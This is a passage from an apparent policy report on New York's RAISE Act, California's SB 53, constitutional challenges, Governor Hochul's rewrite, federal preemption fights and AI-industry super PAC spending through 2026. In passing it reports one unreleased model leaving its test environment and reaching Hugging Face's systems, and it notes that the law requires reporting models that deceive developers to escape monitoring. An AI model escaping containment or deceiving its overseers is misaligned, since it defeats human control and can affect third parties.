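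Bores said he had sent early drafts to the leading AI companies and that some had answered in detail. He told Transformer that venture capital groups in California had declined to propose specific edits and then spent money to kill the bill. Senator Wiener had made a similar complaint about a16z and Y Combinator in 2024.

### Compelled speech

NetChoice also argued that RAISE violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. In 2024 the group had won a ruling from the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court against part of a California law on children's online safety. The law required businesses to report on how their products might harm children, and the court held that this compelled them to give opinions. Hedger argued that RAISE did the same by requiring developers to describe how they would "reduce the risk of critical harm".

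The sponsors do not seem to have answered this argument in public, though they had several possible replies. Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind courts in New York. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about their own services. The California law asked companies to judge which content might harm children, while RAISE dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers. These replies work better for disclosures about which tests a developer ran, which is a matter of fact, than for disclosures about whether its protections are adequate, which is partly a matter of opinion.

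If NetChoice is right, its argument is a bigger threat to SB 53 than it was to the original RAISE Act, because SB 53 consists mostly of disclosure rules. A court could have struck down the disclosure rules in the original RAISE Act and left its ban on dangerous releases in place.

### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this a limit on state laws, the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even where Congress has passed no law. Under a test from 1970 called Pike balancing, a state law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

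*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), by a16z staff members Perault and Ramaswamy, argued that RAISE might fail this test. The main obstacle to that argument was *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever the farm was. The Court noted that farmers could follow California's rule everywhere, keep separate herds for California or stop selling there.

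Perault and Ramaswamy replied that AI developers have no such choices. RAISE applied to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". A company in Washington State that never dealt with a New Yorker could therefore come under the law because someone else used its model in New York. A developer cannot write a safety protocol for only one state, and it cannot pass on the cost of compliance by raising the price of a free product. The argument that developers cannot leave the state is strongest for open models, whose developers have no practical way to keep them out of New York.

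The rest of the argument is weaker. The Court held in *Ross* that compliance costs alone do not make a burden unconstitutional, and that the clause does not protect a business's preferred way of operating. Perault and Ramaswamy conceded that a judge might see offering free products as just such a preference. They also emphasised costs to small startups, though the bill covered almost none of them. As for benefits, they wrote that RAISE lacked "a single provision that strengthens protections" against harmful use. Yet they had already quoted its requirement for "appropriate safeguards", and they went on to warn that the law could stop a developer from releasing a model, which would be a protection if the model were dangerous.

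The American Innovators Network commissioned its own legal memo from Arnold & Porter, *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, dated 2 December 2025, while Hochul was considering the RAISE Act. The network's published analysis, *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech*, cited a 2025 appeals court ruling against a Minnesota law on drug prices. The court objected to Minnesota's control over prices in sales outside the state, but RAISE set no prices.

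Gounardes defended state action by saying that Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag". a16z's staff were right that Congress's inaction gives states no extra power. But states already have the power to protect their residents, so a court would still have to weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. Ramaswamy and Perault wrote in a later essay, *The Evidence Gap* (2026), that judges "almost never have the data to do this well", which makes the result of any lawsuit hard to predict.

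### Hochul's rewrite

Opponents had failed to stop RAISE in the legislature, where members received 79 letters about the bill, 73 of them in support, according to San Francisco Public Press's count. Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to act. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their state lobbying on bills like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Both sides also helped fund Hochul's re-election campaign. San Francisco Public Press, citing the *New York Times*, reported that Bores co-hosted an October fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000. Hochul later raised money in San Francisco with help from the investor Ron Conway and Julie Samuels, president of the trade group Tech:NYC, which had lobbied against RAISE.

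In the second week of December, Hochul sent the legislature a new draft that replaced the whole bill with text almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Gounardes responded on X that New York could lead on AI safety or "cave to the pressure" of technology companies and investors. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that talks stalled at first because the governor treated her draft as a best offer. Legislators then won back several provisions, and she signed the bill on 19 December, eight days after a federal executive order against state AI laws.

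| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | Hochul's draft, December 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | Ban removed | Ban removed |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $100 million of spending on training frontier models | California's revenue test | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | Reduced | $1 million, then $3 million |
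| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Safety plans | Detailed description of protections | How the developer "approaches" risks | How it "handles" risks, in detail |
| Dedicated oversight office | None | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

Opponents who had asked for a veto did not get one, but they got much of what they had argued for. Removing the ban on risky releases took away the state's most direct means of keeping a dangerous model off the market. The new revenue test exempts some well-funded laboratories from the main duties. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, which was thought to be training large models while earning nothing. City & State noted that Chinese developers with modest revenue may also be exempt.

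The amended law kept the 72-hour reporting deadline but applies it to fewer events. Under the June version, developers had to report the theft of a model's weights whether or not anyone was harmed. The amended law copies California's definition, under which a theft counts only if someone dies or is hurt. San Francisco Public Press concluded that the law had changed from an early warning system into a record of disasters. This is mostly right, but developers must still report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed.

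The legislators' clearest gain was the oversight office, which was not in the June bill or in Hochul's draft. It can write rules, and large developers will fund it through fees. California's law has no equivalent, and Wiener had given up the attorney general's power to update SB 53's definitions by regulation. Companies that wanted New York to copy California therefore got a regulator that could later require more of them.

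Hochul wrote in her signing memorandum that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a criticism similar to NetChoice's complaint about vague standards. Bores blamed pressure from the largest technology companies, while Samuels argued that matching California would help create a national standard, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. These explanations are hard to separate because the talks were private. Hochul may have yielded to lobbying or preferred a text that another Democratic governor had just signed. Even if she preferred that text, the industry had some influence, because its objections had already helped to shape SB 53.

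The legislature passed the chapter amendment in early 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Tech:NYC (2025) had welcomed the agreement in December as a step towards consistent rules. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for her changes but still objected to separate state laws. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that he was "happy where we ended" and would try again to regain what he had lost.

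### How the AI companies' positions changed

The large developers said little about RAISE in public while its text could still change. When it passed in June 2025, Anthropic had no official position. Jack Clark, one of its founders, worried that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Gounardes told TechCrunch, in *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, that this criticism "misses the mark". OpenAI, Google and Meta did not answer the outlet's request for comment. Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support in December, after Hochul had secured the rewrite.

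OpenAI's view of SB 53 changed more. On 22 August 2026 it asked California to add monitoring of models during training and stricter cybersecurity rules to the law, according to Goryachev (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its unreleased models had left its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI cited the incident as evidence that voluntary safeguards were not enough. In 2024 it had argued that only Congress should regulate frontier models. CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* describes the company's later strategy, which OpenAI called "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws first and Congress then turns them into a national standard.

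## The push to override state laws and the Leading the Future super PAC

While California and New York were debating SB 53 and RAISE, parts of the technology industry were asking Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress had agreed, the two states could not have enforced their new laws. Some investors who backed this effort also began raising money to defeat legislators who wrote such laws.

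### The patchwork argument

The main argument for preemption is that a patchwork of differing state laws costs companies more than one national standard would. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily make a separate version for each state. It must track every state's definitions, deadlines and reports, and where they differ it may have to follow the strictest rule everywhere. Small companies have less revenue to cover the legal costs. In his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), President Donald Trump complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and said it was hardest on startups.

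The argument is stronger against state AI laws in general than against the frontier laws. The main duties in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act fall only on large developers, so startups have little to comply with. The two laws are also nearly alike, and a developer can often satisfy both by following the stricter one, for example by reporting every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline. But each new state can add requirements. Illinois legislators passed a frontier bill in 2026 that also requires an independent audit, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

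Many opponents of preemption agreed that a single national standard would be better, but they objected that Congress had not written one, so a moratorium on state laws would leave no rules in place. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this argument in the *New York Times* in June 2025. A moratorium might also make a federal law less likely, because companies already free of state rules would have less reason to bargain for national ones. A ten-year ban would not have required Congress to act, though supporters could reply that it would give Congress time to do so.

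### The moratorium in the budget bill

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws to their budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE had passed yet. The *Financial Times* reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium.

The Senate was using a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws to get certain grants from the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet connections.

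Accounts differed on how much money the states stood to lose. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said that a revised version of the moratorium still held $42 billion "hostage", according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. But Bullock (2025) writes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the final drafts put a state's existing grant at risk only if the state accepted a share of $500 million in new funding. If so, a state could have protected both its grant and its laws by turning down the new money.

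The condition would also have been least effective against the states with frontier bills. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whom Bullock quotes, pointed out that California and New York could afford to refuse the money and keep their laws, while smaller conservative states with large rural populations could not.

Many Republicans objected to the moratorium on state AI laws. Axios (2025) reported that some valued their own states' AI laws and disliked the risk to internet grants. Others argued that the moratorium would allow more deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people), endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup (2025). In a statement, Cantwell counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents.

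Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, according to Inside Privacy. She then abandoned it, explaining that Congress should pass its own laws on children's online safety and privacy before blocking the states' laws. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) prints her statement. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell that removed the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

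The vote margin overstates senators' opposition to preemption. By the time of the vote, Cruz himself was urging the Senate to remove the provision, according to a Politico report quoted by Hendrix. Senators who favored preemption therefore had no reason left to vote to keep it.

### The defence bill and the executive order

In the autumn, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led a second attempt at preemption through the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress almost always passes it. In November, Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to the Leading the Future super PAC, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a national standard. Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose preemption, and negotiators left preemption out of the bill. McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through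 Federal Preemption* (2026) describes the order that Trump signed on 11 December as a response to this second failure.

The order's legal reasoning shows the industry's influence more clearly than any public record of lobbying does. The order states that some state laws interfere with interstate commerce, and Bullock presumes this refers to the argument a16z had published in September. It also directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that may violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information, which was NetChoice's argument against RAISE.

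An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and it cannot void a state law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law, but Congress writes federal law, and an agency's regulations can override state law only where Congress has given the agency that power. This order told officials to challenge state laws in court, publish a list of "onerous" ones, and withhold some federal money from states with laws on the list.

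The Justice Department's litigation task force can sue a state, but a judge decides the case. Bullock expects the interstate commerce argument to fail against the frontier laws, because the Supreme Court's *Ross* decision on pork leaves most judgements about costs and benefits to legislatures. He adds that companies could have brought the same suits themselves, but by December 2025 he knew of none against the best-known state AI laws.

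The funding conditions could have a larger effect. They apply to over $21 billion of BEAD money that states had planned to spend on things other than building networks. States could argue that Congress set a formula for dividing this money and never allowed officials to withhold it over AI laws. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled for states in a similar case, in which the Transportation Department had required states to help with immigration enforcement in order to receive grants. But the BEAD statute makes the programme's decisions unusually hard to challenge, and Bullock thinks the outcome is uncertain. Even a state that expected to win might drop an AI bill to avoid waiting years for its money.

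The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was also instructed to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard would directly threaten SB 53 and RAISE if the FCC had the authority to adopt it, but Congress gave the FCC power over telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption whom Bullock cites, concluded that the FCC was "highly unlikely" to succeed.

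A leaked draft of the order had criticised SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation. The signed version named only a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. Bullock took the change as a sign that the administration was somewhat less likely to target SB 53, though he still thought it probably would.

### How the administration carried out the order

The first court action came on 24 April 2026, when the Justice Department (2026) moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument has no obvious use against SB 53 or RAISE. The department did not mention the task force, although Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggests that the order may have prompted it to join the case.

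The Commerce Department's list of onerous laws was due on 11 March, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), but the department had not published it when Jenner & Block wrote about the Colorado case. The broadband conditions were also late. At a House hearing on 30 June, the official in charge of BEAD promised guidance "this summer" on about $20 billion in delayed funds, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Senators from both parties were still asking for the guidance in late September, Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported. Until the department published its conditions, no state could be sure that dropping an AI law would bring it any money.

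A policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans wrote some of them. The Illinois frontier bill passed almost unanimously, even though it included the outside audits that California and New York had dropped.

### Leading the Future

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. Its early backers included a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway. It works through two affiliated super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, runs advertisements about policy and does not have to name its donors.

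Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections and that a16z also helped to fund. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent heavily against candidates who wanted stricter rules, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. It took credit for the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake also gave smaller sums to candidates who were certain to win, which raised its success rate. The method relies on fear, since the super PAC may not have to spend anything against legislators who have seen a colleague lose after opposing the industry.

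Leading the Future announced a total of around $100 million at its launch, a figure that *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) takes from WIRED. That total included pledges, but a super PAC reports donations to the Federal Election Commission only after receiving them. Filings reviewed by *Fortune* show that a16z's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. The Brockmans were also among the largest donors.

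A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. According to Sledge, Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. Such a gift can still free other donors' money for campaigning. Meta set up its own committees for state elections, one for California and another for the rest of the country.

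### The campaign against Alex Bores

On 17 November 2025 Leading the Future named Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of RAISE, as its first target. Bores was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The group's leaders described RAISE as an example of the patchwork of state laws they opposed. Hochul had not yet decided what to do about the bill, and no public evidence shows that the announcement affected her decision the following month.

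Leading the Future later said that it supports RAISE as enacted. This is consistent with its earlier criticism, since Hochul had removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. But it means the group spent millions of dollars opposing Bores, who helped write a law it supported, when defeating him could no longer change that law. Its aim was more likely to discourage legislators elsewhere from writing something like the original bill. Some of the advertisements were unrelated to AI policy and attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose customers include the US immigration authorities.

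Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, according to Stan. Sledge calculated from federal filings that Leading the Future and Public First spent a combined $21.3 million on him. That leaves about $13.2 million from Public First in his favour, though Stan puts it at about $15 million. By Sledge's figures, the race accounted for 42% of the two networks' spending in that year's primaries.

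Bores lost in June 2026, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. How much the advertising mattered is unclear. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by about $5 million, and Lasher had the advantage of being a former aide to Jerrold Nadler, who was retiring from the seat. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally. Bores's defeat may still have worked as a warning to state legislators thinking of running for Congress, who would notice the $8.1 million and could not count on Public First to match it.

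### The November elections

Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to WIRED's reporting in Stan. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become, particularly because of data centres and the threat to jobs.

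Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, their largest outlay on a competitive race, backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races also lost, by *Fortune*'s count. Since the losers included Public First's candidates, and Democrats won both houses of Congress, the results are better evidence of a bad year for Republicans than of voters' views on preemption.

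Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future, also did badly. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to White. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. That weakens the threat that Leading the Future had hoped to copy. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left.

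### Federal bills in 2026

By the summer of 2026, supporters of preemption in Congress were offering a federal standard in exchange for overriding state laws. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal rules.

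Those rules were close to SB 53's, including the revenue test and the thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the penalties were tougher, at up to $1 million a day. The complaint that preemption would leave no rules in place therefore did not apply to this draft. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected instead that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and stop states from responding to new dangers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

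A Senate draft in September went further on safety by placing a legal duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. It would still have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

In November, Trahan released a new version of her bill, the FRONTIER Act, which sets a federal minimum (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). It was one of three main proposals in Congress by early December, along with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

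The bills may lose some Republican votes because they leave out preemption. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version of the bill he wrote with Trahan, although the two are still talking. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and are preparing further bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).
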